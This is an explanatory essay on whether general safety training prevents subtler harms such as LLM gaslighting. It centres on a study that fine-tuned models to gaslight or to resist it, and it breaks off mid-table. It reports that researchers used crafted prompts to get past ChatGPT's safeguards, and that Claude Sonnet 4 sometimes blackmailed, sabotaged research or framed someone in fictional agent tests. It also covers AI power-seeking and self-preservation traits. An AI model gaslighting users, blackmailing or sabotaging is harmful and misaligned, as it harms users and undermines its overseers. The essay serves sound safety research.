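# Does general safety training cover new kinds of AI manipulation? The case for and against treating each kind as a separate threat

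## What does it mean to ask whether general safety training covers a new harm?

General safety training is the part of a language model's training that makes it broadly helpful and harmless without targeting any specific harm. It is the main reason a chatbot declines to explain how to build a bomb. Researchers also study subtler harms, such as manipulation, in which a chatbot influences people by bypassing their reasoning. When someone names a new kind of manipulation, people often disagree about whether it needs its own tests, training data or safeguards, or whether general safety training already prevents it. A harm's coverage is the extent to which general safety training prevents it.

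Gaslighting, which means leading people to distrust their own memory, perception or judgement, is a good first example. *Can a Large Language Model be a Gaslighter?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who loves travel and tells a chatbot that he has failed his maths test. The chatbot replies that perhaps his passion for travelling distracted him from the course, though nothing he wrote supports that. Li and colleagues read the reply as gaslighting because it may make him doubt his understanding of his own hobby, and through that his ability to interpret his own life. Slides from a 2025 talk by Li and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a flute player says she always thought she played for love of music but that she may also have wanted validation. The model Llama 2 replies with talk of unresolved issues and unconscious motivations.

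A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can't avoid such replies by refusing, because neither user has asked for anything dangerous and both deserve an answer. If safety training prevents these replies, it must do so by shaping what the model writes in its answers.

### How the training works and how developers check it

Developers first train a language model to predict the text in an enormous collection of writing. At that stage, it will continue a cruel conversation as fluently as a kind one. Developers then train it further, usually by more than one method.

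The simplest kind of safety training is fine-tuning on example answers. Developers collect conversations with good replies, including refusals of harmful requests, and adjust the model to make those replies more probable. If h is the conversation so far and w⁺ is a good reply of n tokens (words or pieces of words), the training raises the sum of log p(token | h and the earlier tokens of w⁺) over all n tokens.

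Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same conversation, one of which a person or another model has judged better. A common version, direct preference optimisation, minimises the average over all pairs of

−log σ( β log [π(w⁺|h) / π₀(w⁺|h)] − β log [π(w⁻|h) / π₀(w⁻|h)] )

Here w⁻ is the worse reply, π is the model in training, and π₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The quantity shrinks as the better reply's probability, measured relative to the frozen copy, rises compared with the worse reply's. The formula doesn't include the reason one reply was better, so the model has to learn it from the pairs. Much of the argument about coverage concerns how broad a lesson it learns.

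Developers may also write down principles, have a model use them to compare or revise replies, and then use the results in the other two kinds of training. The wording of a principle such as "respect the user's judgement" covers gaslighting, but that doesn't guarantee that the trained model will follow the principle in a chat about a failed maths test.

Developers commonly check the result with a refusal test, in which they send the model a list of harmful requests and count the harmful answers. The attack success rate is the share of these requests that get a harmful answer, so lower is safer. Li and colleagues tested three small open models of the time on one such list, the 200 questions of DangerousQA. Llama 2 had an attack success rate of zero. Vicuna's was 49% when the question stood alone and 88% when the researchers wrapped it in a template for step-by-step reasoning, so the rate depends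 on how the question is asked as well as on the model. The test could not have counted the reply to the travel lover, because no harmful request came before it. Li and colleagues conclude that a model can pass a refusal test and still be a potential gaslighter.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

Manipulation influences a person by bypassing or impairing their reasoning. Rational persuasion offers facts, reasons and evidence, and leaves the person free to weigh them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) treats deception, which is deliberately causing false beliefs, as a kind of manipulation. It treats coercion as separate because coercion forcibly narrows a person's options, whereas manipulation interferes with how the person chooses among them.

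Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, characterizes it by how it relates to rational persuasion, deception and coercion, and holds that philosophy still lacks a broad theory of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, groups most existing accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each kind faces counterexamples. Defining manipulation as hidden influence covers gaslighting but leaves out nagging, which its target can hardly fail to notice. Nagging does fit a definition based on pressure, but that definition leaves out misdirection.

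The entry opens with ten tactics that an imaginary character, Irving, might use on another, Tonya. Half of them have everyday names: guilt trip, gaslighting, peer pressure, negging and emotional blackmail. If trickery and pressure work by different mechanisms, a model that has stopped using one may still use the other. But the list reaches ten tactics before any theorist has tried to complete it, so a separate research programme for each one looks unrealistic.

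Another difficulty is that Akbulut and colleagues' definition of manipulation requires the influencer to circumvent the other person's reasoning deliberately, and it is far from clear when, if ever, a language model does something deliberately. The researchers can leave this question open in their experiments because they count the manipulative cues in a model's text, which they call propensity, and separately record how far people's beliefs or actions change, which they call efficacy. They draw a matching distinction between process harms and outcome harms, and treat circumventing someone's reasoning as a process harm whether or not a harmful outcome follows.

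### What counts as gaslighting

The word "gaslighting" comes from a story, filmed in 1944, in which a husband dims and brightens the lamps and tells his wife she is imagining it. The word became so common that Merriam-Webster made it the word of the year for 2022, as Kirk-Giannini recounts in *Dilemmatic Gaslighting*. The dictionary describes gaslighting as psychological manipulation that usually goes on for an extended period, but the reply to the travel lover is a single sentence.

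Li and colleagues took their theory from *Gaslighting, First- and Second-Order*, by the philosopher Podosky (2020). In first-order gaslighting, two people share a concept but disagree about whether it applies, and the hearer comes to doubt her ability to judge while still trusting the concept. In second-order gaslighting, they disagree about which concept to use, and she doubts her judgement because she has come to doubt her concept. Podosky's doctoral thesis, *Barriers to Change, Possibilities for Resistance* (2021), gives the example of a woman who tells a male colleague that John brushed up against her at work and calls it sexual harassment. If the colleague answers that he is sure it was an accident, he disputes the facts, and any gaslighting is first-order. If he answers that something so trivial isn't sexual harassment, he disputes what the term means, and any gaslighting is second-order.

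Podosky names three wrongs that belong to the second-order form:

- Metalinguistic deprivation: one speaker has less say than the other in settling which concept a word will express.
- Conceptual obscuration: a speaker who suffers this injustice gives up an accurate concept for a nearby inaccurate one, and loses knowledge as a result.
- Perspectival subversion: after persistent challenges to her concepts, she stops trusting her own conceptual judgement and defers to the gaslighter's.

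The maths-test reply is a doubtful case by Podosky's own standard. For him, gaslighting has to be apt to make hearers doubt their ability to interpret things, and persuading someone that he is wrong on one point is not enough. If the speaker does not intend to cause this doubt, the hearer must also already suffer from systematic epistemic injustice (unfair treatment as a knower) that disposes them to self-doubt. Podosky adds this condition to exclude innocent cases, such as when a couple disagree about the cost of dinner and the one who was wrong concludes that their mind is defective. A travel lover who failed a test may be closer to that couple than to the woman in the office.

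The definition of gaslighting affects any measurement of it. Counting every unsupported remark about a user's character will produce a much higher figure than applying Podosky's conditions, which depend on facts about the user's place in society that a transcript may not contain. Two researchers could therefore agree on everything a model writes and still disagree about whether its safety training covers gaslighting.

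### Two meanings of "manipulation attack"

In one sense of "AI manipulation," an attacker makes a model manipulate its user. The attacker can do this with a prompt or by training the model further on manipulative conversations, and Li and colleagues tried both. The dispute about coverage is mainly about this kind of harm and cases where a model manipulates someone during ordinary use, without an attacker.

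In the other sense, someone manipulates the model. A user might falsely insist that a correct answer is wrong until the model gives it up. Zhu et al. (2025), in *Benchmarking Gaslighting Negation Attacks Against Reasoning Models*, tried this on three reasoning models, OpenAI's o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On questions they had built for the purpose, accuracy fell by more than 53% on average. *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (2026) applies the same pressure to models that answer questions about videos, and the results vary widely between models. After the false contradiction, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 67% to 61%, while Qwen3-VL's fell from 66% to 24%.

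These experiments test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when that means saying something false or acting against their interests. The two lines of work measure different things, but their results are easy to confuse because both use the word "gaslighting". A model might talk users out of trusting their own judgement even if it stands by its answers when they falsely contradict it, and a model that gives in at the first objection might never do so.

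### Degrees of separate treatment

People who say that a harm "deserves to be treated separately" may mean at least five different things, each of which needs a different justification.

| Degree | What it involves | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| A name | A label and a definition | The cases have enough in common to study together |
| A test | A measurement of how often a model does it | Existing tests could miss it |
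| Training data | Examples of the harm and of better replies, for use in training | General training leaves a real failure rate, and the same effort spent on general training would reduce it less |
| A dedicated defence | A filter, monitor or standing instruction aimed at the harm | The harm that remains after training outweighs the cost of running the defence |
| A rule | A law or company policy that refers to the harm | The harm is serious, and the definition is clear enough to enforce |

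Training data, filters and instructions aimed at one named harm all count as targeted defences. Naming a harm or testing for it does not change the model. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a safety test for AI systems in the role of a mental health counsellor, tests for gaslighting separately and grades it by severity, from subtle forms that the client still has room to correct to forms that undermine the client's awareness of danger and block protective action. A developer could use such a scale without building a gaslighting dataset. Li and colleagues did create training material, using ChatGPT to write 2,000 gaslighting conversations and safe replies to replace the manipulative ones. Rules are a different kind of step, and they need not follow the researchers' categories. The EU's AI Act, for instance, prohibits certain manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant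 harm.

The argument for relying on general training is that a well-trained model has learned to be honest and to serve the interests of the person it is talking to. Telling a stranger, without evidence, that his hobby made him fail an exam violates both standards, whatever the tactic is called. People can name manipulative tactics much faster than they can build datasets against them, and work on one tactic takes time and money from work that might have reduced them all. On this view, supporters of a gaslighting dataset would have to show that it reduces gaslighting more than the same effort spent on general training would.

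Supporters of separate treatment point to the material that developers use for training and testing. If it consists largely of openly dangerous requests, it contains little that resembles manipulation, which can appear in a sympathetic reply to a harmless message and build over many turns. The people or models who compare replies may even prefer the manipulative one. Developers who looked only at refusals would then find no problem. Li and colleagues compare refusing dangerous questions to obeying valid law, and not gaslighting to obeying moral law, because someone can obey the first and still break the second.

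A reader can accept much of both arguments. Coverage is a claim about how models behave, so even someone who expects it to be high has a reason to want a test. If a developer finds gaslighting in two of 1,000 test conversations, the test was still worth running, but a dataset aimed at gaslighting would have almost nothing left to remove. If the count is 200, general training has failed to cover the harm, but gaslighting data may not be the remedy. More training on honest and considerate replies might lower the count just as far and reduce guilt-tripping as well. The added value of the targeted data is whatever harm it prevents beyond that. A dedicated defence without a test is much harder to justify, because a developer who installs a filter against gaslighting but never measures gaslighting can't know whether the filter works.

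## What did the gaslighting study find in models already trained to be safe?

In a study presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, Li and colleagues gave several models a gaslighting test, trained three of them on gaslighting data, and ran the test again. They also gave those three a refusal test before and after the training. All of the models are now several generations old, so the scores reflect earlier safety training.

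### The models and their safety training

Li and colleagues trained versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral with about seven billion parameters each. They included a GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT for comparison.

Of the three models, Llama 2 had by far the most safety training. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta used example answers and human comparisons of replies to train it. Meta also trained a second model to predict which reply people would judge safest, and used its scores to train Llama 2 further. Annotators wrote prompts to provoke unsafe answers in three categories: crime, hateful or harmful activities such as self-harm and discrimination, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine and law. The developers listed psychological manipulation only as a trick that users might try on the model. Llama 2 is therefore a good test of whether general safety training covers gaslighting,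 because its safety training was heavy but did not name gaslighting.

The other two are weaker examples of safety-trained models. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2* describes the model as a quick demonstration with no moderation mechanisms. LMSYS made Vicuna by fine-tuning Llama 2 on about 125,000 conversations that users had shared online, and LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* mentions no safety training stage. Those conversations were with ChatGPT, though, so Vicuna picked up some of ChatGPT's caution, as *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) notes of an earlier version.

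### Building the gaslighting data

Li and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate about 5,000 short descriptions of a person's situation, such as failing a maths exam. They kept 2,000, using an algorithm designed to make the two most similar descriptions in the set as different as possible. They matched each situation with a persona, a few facts about a fictional person. ChatGPT then wrote a plan to undermine that person, based on one of Podosky's three wrongs, and a conversation in which a psychologist carries out the plan. The researchers needed specially designed prompts to get past ChatGPT's safeguards.

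The 2,000 conversations average 14.5 messages, about seven of them from the psychologist. Metalinguistic deprivation accounts for 689 conversations, conceptual obscuration for 702 and perspectival subversion for 609. About 7% involve gender bias, although social inequality has a much larger role in Podosky's theory.

ChatGPT made 2,000 safe counterparts to the gaslighting conversations by rewriting the psychologist's messages as comforting ones and leaving the other person's messages unchanged. In one gaslighting conversation, the psychologist complains that Penny spends all day knitting instead of being productive. In the safe version, the psychologist is delighted that Penny has found a new activity. Penny replies to both with "I guess I could be more productive," which doesn't fit the compliment. The safe conversations are less coherent because of such unchanged replies.

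The researchers set aside 124 conversations for testing and 124 for validation, which left 1,752 for training. They grouped similar conversations before splitting them so that the test would not repeat the training material.

### Scoring the replies

In the test, a model sees a conversation in which the psychologist has already been gaslighting someone, and it writes the psychologist's next message. The test conversations allow for 868 such replies per model. GPT-4 scored each reply from 0 to 5 on eight measures. Two are how supportive and how empathetic the reply is, and the other six are how far it could cause self-doubt, depression, self-blame, confusion, anxiety and low self-esteem.

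Li and colleagues invert the six harm scores so that higher is always better. The average is then

[supportive + empathetic + the sum of (5 − harm score) over the six harms] / 8

Llama 2 scored 4.42 for support and 4.19 for empathy, and its six harm scores add up to 4.09. Its average is therefore (4.42 + 4.19 + 30 − 4.09) / 8, or about 4.31.

Two people scored 248 replies from three versions of Vicuna to check GPT-4's judgement. GPT-4 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The researchers measured agreement with Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two judges rank the replies in the same order and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated. Across the eight questions, it ranged from 0.61 to 0.81 between GPT-4 and either person, and from 0.43 to 0.75 between the two people.

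That reasonably supports using GPT-4 to rank replies, but it doesn't show that a GPT-4 score of 1 means what a person would mean by 1. The researchers also chose the 248 replies to spread GPT-4's scores across the scale, and it is easier to agree on how to rank very different replies than mostly mild ones.

The eight questions also don't fully capture gaslighting, because none of them covers whether a reply is unfounded or whether it would lead people to distrust their own interpretation of events. As a result, an honest remark about someone's spending could lose points for causing self-blame, and empty praise could score well.

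### Did the safer models gaslight less?

Li and colleagues tested refusal with 200 questions that Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues had generated with an OpenAI model in *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!* (2022). All the questions are openly toxic, and one of the seed examples was a request for bomb-making instructions. The table shows how the models did before any gaslighting training.

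| Model | Average gaslighting-test score (higher is better) | Mean of the six harm scores (lower is better) | Attack success rate on direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 3.78 | 1.10 | 49.4% |
| Mistral | 4.26 | 0.68 | 29.0% |
| Llama 2 | 4.31 | 0.68 | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 4.38 | 0.49 | No figure |

The three open models rank in the same order on both tests, as one would expect if general safety training also reduced gaslighting. But three models would rank in the same order by chance one time in six, and the gaps between their scores aren't proportional. Vicuna and Mistral differ by 20 percentage points in attack success rate and by 0.48 points on the gaslighting test. Mistral and Llama 2 differ by 29 percentage points in attack success rate but only 0.05 points on the gaslighting test.

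Even that small lead comes entirely from Llama 2's warmer tone. On the six harm scores the two models are practically tied, and Llama 2 is slightly worse on self-doubt, at 1.14 against Mistral's 1.09. Llama 2's developers had trained it extensively to handle dangerous requests. Mistral had no moderation mechanisms, yet GPT-4 judged its replies no more harmful to the person reading them. This is the study's best evidence that a model's success at refusing dangerous requests can be a poor guide to how readily it gaslights.

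Comparing Llama 2 with Vicuna suggests the opposite. Both come from the same pretrained model, so they differ mainly in their later training, and Llama 2's mean harm score is 38% lower. Its safety training may explain the difference. But Meta also trained Llama 2 on far more preferences about helpfulness than about safety (roughly 900,000 examples against 100,000 in one of its experiments), and people who compare replies for helpfulness probably prefer ones that don't belittle them. This comparison can't separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

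### What the gaslighting data changed

Li and colleagues trained each open model in five ways. Two were meant to make it gaslight and three to stop it.

| Training | Earlier replies in the conversation | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Gaslighting | To write the gaslighting reply |
| G2 | Gaslighting | As G1, then to prefer the gaslighting reply to the safe one |
| S1 | Safe | To write the safe reply |
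| S2 | Gaslighting | To write the safe reply |
| S3 | Gaslighting | As S2, then to prefer the safe reply to the gaslighting one |

S1 trains the model to give the safe reply w⁺ after a conversation history with safe replies, h⁺, by raising log p(w⁺|h⁺). S2 does the same after a history with gaslighting replies, h⁻, by raising log p(w⁺|h⁻). S3 continues from S2 with direct preference optimisation on pairs of safe and gaslighting replies. Once the data existed, S1, S2 and G1 each took about an hour of computing, and S3 and G2 each took about four.

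The harmful training lowered average scores for all three models, by 27% for Vicuna, 29% for Llama 2 and 32% for Mistral. G2 lowered them more than G1 did. Llama 2 had already been through extensive safety training, but training on about 1,750 conversations still made it gaslight, at least on this test.

The protective training worked too, as the average scores show.

| Model | Before | After S1 | After S2 | After S3 | Gain from S3 |
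|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 3.78 | 4.10 | 4.60 | 4.77 | 26.24% |
| Mistral | 4.26 | 4.53 | 4.73 | 4.76 | 11.53% |
| Llama 2 | 4.31 | 4.52 | 4.69 | 4.73 | 9.60% |

The study reports that protective training strengthened the models by 12.05%, the mean gain across nine combinations of three models and three kinds of training (S1, S2 and S3). In their conference slides, Li and colleagues attribute the 12% to S3 alone, but S3's mean gain is 15.8%, compared with 13.8% for S2 and 6.6% for S1. Individual gains range from 4.8% for Llama 2 with S1 to 26.24% for Vicuna with S3.

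For each kind of protective training, the gain was smallest where the starting score was highest. People who favour general training would expect this, since a better-trained model has fewer faults for a targeted dataset to fix. The scale's upper limit also explains some of the pattern, because a model that starts at 4.31 out of 5 can improve by at most 16%, while Vicuna could improve by 32%. S3 closed 81% of the gap to a perfect 5 for Vicuna, 67% for Mistral and 60% for Llama 2. The targeted data again helped Llama 2, the model with the most safety training, the least, but it still closed more than half of the gap.

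S2 beat S1 on every model. Li and colleagues attribute this to the gaslighting replies in S2's training conversations, which taught the models to answer well after a bad start. Their test always begins with such replies, so S2 and S3 also had the advantage of training data in the same format as the test.

Results also varied somewhat across Podosky's categories of gaslighting. Before training, Vicuna did worst on conversations built around metalinguistic deprivation and perspectival subversion. After S3, it was most resistant to conceptual obscuration. If even types of gaslighting respond differently to the same training, a developer can't assume that one average describes them all.

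### Effects on dangerous questions

Some of the gaslighting data changed how the models handled dangerous requests, though none of it was meant to teach a model to refuse them. The table gives attack success rates for questions asked directly.

| Model | Before | S1 | S2 | S3 | G1 | G2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 49.4% | 21.1% | 32.7% | 25.0% | 47.2% | 63.3% |
| Mistral | 29.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 12.0% |
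| Llama 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 1.0% |

Mistral gave harmful answers to 58 of the 200 questions before training and to only two after S1. This is transfer, where training on one kind of harm changes behaviour on another. Llama 2 had no room to improve. After harmful training had cut its gaslighting score by 29%, it still answered at most two of the dangerous questions, so a developer who relied on that refusal test would have seen almost no change.

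Li and colleagues explain the pattern with their comparison to moral and valid law, suggesting that not gaslighting is the more fundamental standard. If so, learning it would also lead a model to give fewer dangerous answers, but a model could abandon it and might still refuse dangerous questions.

The comparison fits the Llama 2 result and the drop in dangerous answers after protective training, but it fits the rest of the table less well. If resistance to gaslighting were driving the refusals, the training that raised Vicuna's gaslighting score most should also have cut its dangerous answers most. On direct questions, however, S1 produced by far the smallest gain on gaslighting and the largest fall in dangerous answers. With questions wrapped in a step-by-step template, the order reversed, and the rate of dangerous answers was 73% after S1, 43% after S2 and 39% after S3. Shaikh and colleagues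 had already found that this template has a large effect. One OpenAI model discouraged harmful behaviour in 78% of its direct answers, but in only 25% when prompted to think step by step.

The Mistral result is a bigger problem for the explanation. Training Mistral to gaslight also made it safer on dangerous questions, with attack success falling from 29% to 11% after G1 and 12% after G2. Li and colleagues argue that breaking a moral standard need not lead to breaking a legal one. That would explain a lack of change, but not an improvement in safety. Vicuna did become less safe after G2. These experiments could not have refuted an explanation that allows harmful training to raise the attack success rate, lower it or leave it unchanged.

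Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested their method only on models that already had safety training. Their comparison is even harder to interpret because transfer appeared only in Mistral and Vicuna, which had little safety training, while the one model with extensive safety training started at zero.

Other explanations are at least as plausible. In all the training conversations, both harmful and protective, a psychologist talks about someone's feelings. A model that has learned to talk this way may respond to a dangerous question by expressing concern or asking a probing question instead of giving instructions. Such a reply would count as safe in the attack success rate. This would explain both of Mistral's results, but not Vicuna's after G2.

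Alternatively, different harms may depend on the same mechanism inside a model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports one shared across harm types. In the model Qwen2.5-14B, removing selected weights made replies to ordinary questions less harmful after training on bad advice. If gaslighting and dangerous instructions both use such a mechanism, training against one could also suppress the other, even if neither is more fundamental.

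The results support both sides of the dispute over whether general safety training covers gaslighting. If safety training on gaslighting data also reduces dangerous answers, the harms are connected, and general safety training might reduce gaslighting too. But Llama 2 had stopped giving dangerous answers altogether, and its gaslighting score still had room to improve.

### Toxicity filters and helpfulness tests

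Li and colleagues also tried two checks that developers can use besides refusal tests. One was a widely used toxicity detector, a small language model trained on toxic comments. At its normal threshold, it flagged four replies from the original Vicuna and five from the version trained to gaslight with G2. At a much stricter threshold, it flagged 21 and 36, and these replies tended to contain mildly rude words such as "mediocre" and "selfishness". For Llama 2 after G2, it flagged one reply at the normal threshold and seven at the stricter one.

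The detector clearly can't distinguish a model trained to gaslight from the original. Li and colleagues conclude that it greatly underestimates the number of gaslighting replies, but they score replies on a graded scale and set no cut-off for what counts as gaslighting, so there is no true number to compare with the detector's. The result is also better evidence about filters for abusive language than about safety training. Developers built such filters to catch insults and slurs, and a sympathetic remark can undermine someone without containing either.

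The researchers also ran MT-Bench, a general test of helpfulness, on the versions of Vicuna. The original averaged 6.11 out of 10. The three protected versions scored between 5.92 and 6.04, a loss of 1% to 3%, with S1 the lowest. Li and colleagues suspect that the awkward safe conversations caused the drop. The G2 version scored 6.17, slightly above the original, so a gaslighting model can score as well on helpfulness as a normal one.

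These results are a good reason to test for gaslighting separately. They are a much weaker reason to train on gaslighting data, because of how Li and colleagues designed the experiment.

### Objections to the design

Every test conversation already contains gaslighting. Li and colleagues noticed early on that models tend to gaslight when earlier replies contain gaslighting, so they built the test around this. Even Llama 2's reply to the flute player came at the end of such a conversation. The original Vicuna and Mistral scored even lower when the gaslighting history was longer.

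This result may reflect imitation more than a tendency to manipulate. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) examines how harmful examples in a prompt can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. The effect was stronger when the prompt presented the harmful answers as behaviour to continue than when it presented them as evidence to consult, and it varied between models. Li and colleagues' test clearly presents gaslighting as behaviour to continue, since the model takes over the role of someone who has been gaslighting all along. An attacker could set up such a conversation, and a bad reply early in a real one could have the same effect. But the test doesn't measure how often Llama 2 would start gaslighting a user who had only mentioned a failed exam.

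Even under this pressure, the harm scores were low. On a scale that runs to 5, Llama 2 averaged 1.14 for self-doubt, 0.88 for low self-esteem, 0.83 for self-blame, 0.64 for anxiety, 0.35 for confusion and 0.26 for depression. One could argue that general training had already dealt with most of the problem. But averages don't show how the harm was spread across replies. A mean of 1.14 for self-doubt could reflect a trace of it in every reply, or a score of 5 for about 200 of the 868 replies and 0 for the rest. A count of seriously harmful replies would distinguish these cases.

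The training and test conversations also came from the same model. ChatGPT wrote the situations, the gaslighting and the safe replies for both, and another OpenAI model did the scoring. Keeping similar conversations out of the test prevents simple memorisation, but the test conversations still have the same style and the same psychologist character as the training data. A model could learn to respond safely when it recognises this kind of conversation and still gaslight a user who asks for help with a cover letter.

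The shared origin also weakens one of Li and colleagues' arguments for specialised training, which is that ChatGPT scored 4.38, well below every model trained with S2 or S3. ChatGPT wrote the safe replies those models learned from, after being instructed to comfort the person and avoid causing self-doubt, so it could evidently produce good replies when told to. A similar instruction might have raised its test score without any training, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

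The protective training may also teach models to comfort users too much. Li and colleagues describe the principle behind S1 as always offering detailed encouragement and comfort, however negative the user's mood. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models, including GPT-4o, to give warmer versions of ordinary replies. Errors on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. When users said they were sad, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the original models'. Two models trained on the same conversations in a cold style did about as well as the originals or better, so the warmth caused the extra errors, not the fine-tuning itself.

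The people in Li and colleagues' conversations are nearly all unhappy, and two of the eight scores directly reward support and empathy. A model could score better by becoming sycophantic, for instance by telling Penny that the debt is nothing to worry about. Refusal tests wouldn't detect this either, because Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the original models did. That finding also makes it less likely that a comforting tone alone explains Mistral's improvement on dangerous questions.

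The psychologist's targets were simulated users, not people. ChatGPT wrote them as characters in a negative mood who would cooperate with the psychologist. Some held on to their own views anyway, and the psychologist kept gaslighting them, which Li and colleagues couldn't explain. The harm scores are GPT-4's predictions of how a reader might feel, so they measure what Akbulut and colleagues call propensity and give only a rough guess of efficacy. There are good ethical reasons not to gaslight volunteers, and newer tests such as *CogManip* (2026) also use simulated users to avoid exposing people to harm.

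The most serious gap for the dispute about coverage is that the study didn't compare gaslighting data with general safety data. S1 used 1,752 conversations with about seven safe replies each, or roughly 12,000 replies. The researchers compared the trained models with versions that had no extra training, but not with copies trained on 12,000 good replies about other subjects. The gains could therefore come from the gaslighting data in particular or from any large set of considerate answers.

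There are reasons to take the second possibility seriously. Llama 2's developers found that the model quickly generalised from safe example answers, and they stopped collecting them after a few thousand. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes models that became broadly harmful after training on insecure computer code, and about 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the problem. Mistral started with so little safety training that almost any careful data might have helped it. Li and colleagues could have used a control group of that kind to show how much of Mistral's fall from 58 harmful answers to two, and of its higher gaslighting score, came from the gaslighting data.

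## Why might safety training carry over to harms it never mentioned?

No developer can list every way a chatbot might harm someone, so safety training always depends on the model behaving well in situations its training data left out. People who expect high coverage argue that this should work because training adjusts weights that the model uses for all its replies. Each example changes the weights slightly, and changes that suit many examples add up, while those that suit only one tend to cancel out. If thousands of good replies share honesty and concern for the user, training should strengthen those qualities generally. The model should then show them in situations the data left out, such as a conversation with a travel lover who has failed a maths test.

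Pretraining makes this carry-over more plausible, because it leaves a model able to imitate considerate people as well as cruel ones. Safety training then only has to make the considerate character the usual one. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, describe a version of this idea called the persona selection model. On this view, pretraining gives a model many characters, or personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant, so a change to the assistant's traits would affect its replies on every subject.

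A model could also learn just a broad concept of harm and refuse whatever fits it. Refusals don't prevent gaslighting, so whether safety training covers gaslighting depends more on whether it gives the model a good character that also shapes its ordinary answers.

### One principle against a list

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested the idea directly at Anthropic in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They asked whether one principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a list of principles against named problems. The five problems they chose were a model's stated desire for power, for self-preservation or for self-replication, its tendency to seek risk, and its insistence on having its own identity.

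Their method, constitutional AI, uses a model in place of human judges. One model wrote questions designed to bring out a trait, and another wrote two replies to each question. A third chose the better reply according to a written principle. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices to score replies. They compared three main versions.

| Preference model | Questions used in training | Principles for choosing the better reply |
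|---|---|---|
| Trait | Questions about the five traits | Four for each trait |
| Special good-for-humanity | The same questions and replies | Nine wordings of the general principle |
| General good-for-humanity | 97,706 questions about a wider range of AI traits | The same nine wordings |

The first two differ only in their principles, so comparing them isolates the effect of naming the traits.

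The researchers tested the preference models on nine sets of about 1,000 questions, each with a harmless answer and a risky one. They counted how often each model scored the harmless answer higher, which would happen about half the time by chance. With 175 billion parameters, the good-for-humanity models nearly matched the trait model on some sets. They did worst on self-identity, where they scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less connected to the good of humanity. If so, a general principle covers a harm less well when the link between them isn't obvious. That could be a problem for gaslighting, because several of the nine wordings concern threats to humanity as a whole, and applying them to a remark about someone's hobby takes some interpretation.

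Model size also mattered. The researchers trained models with 6.4, 13, 22, 52 and 175 billion parameters, and the general principle worked well on the nine sets only at the largest size. Low coverage in the gaslighting study's seven-billion-parameter models may therefore be a poor guide to coverage in larger models.

Some of the learning carried over to harms outside the training data. The general good-for-humanity model recognised conventionally harmful replies better than a preference model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, although none of its training data targeted such replies. The trait model also learned, with what the researchers call acceptable accuracy, to mark down expressions of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends). This is their closest result to manipulation, but it measures whether a model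 can spot a manipulative attitude in a short answer, and a chatbot could manipulate someone without stating such an attitude.

Kundu and colleagues then used the general model's scores to train chat assistants. When they also included helpfulness data, people comparing replies judged the assistant nearly as harmless as one trained with a conventional list of principles. It also expressed much less desire for power or survival. Without the helpfulness data, the assistant became evasive after about 250 training steps.

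The experiment was less general than its single principle makes it sound. Even in the general version, the questions targeted problematic AI traits, so the researchers had removed the list from the principles but not from the questions. A quarter of the assistants' training prompts were attempts to provoke harmful replies. The assistants also tended to answer "no" whenever a test asked whether they would say something, including that a country should welcome immigrants. A yes-or-no test can't distinguish an assistant with better values from one that avoids expressing any view.

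Kundu and colleagues conclude that a general principle can partly replace a long list of detailed ones, but that the detailed ones give finer control over specific harms. They also warn that a model trained on a general principle may seem harmless and still fail in unpredictable ways, because the developer has left the model to interpret what is good for humanity.

### Reasons instead of rules

Anthropic has since moved further from lists. Its earlier constitution for its Claude models was a list of standalone principles, while the one it published in January 2026 mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. *Claude's new constitution* says the company kept firm rules for a few especially dangerous matters, such as help with biological weapons. Claude uses the constitution to create training material for later models, including conversations where it is relevant, replies that fit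 it, and rankings of possible replies.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) argues that judgement combined with a few well-understood rules tends to generalise better than unexplained rules. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when someone discusses emotional topics. A model trained to follow this rule even when doing so doesn't help the person might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person's needs, and apply that lesson elsewhere. A targeted dataset, such as one in which every safe reply is comforting, could have a similar side effect.

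*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence for this approach. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests where it worked as an agent with tools such as email. The tests gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. The researchers trained copies of the model on different data and measured how often each copy misbehaved on average across the three tests.

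| Training data | Approximate size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | None | 22% |
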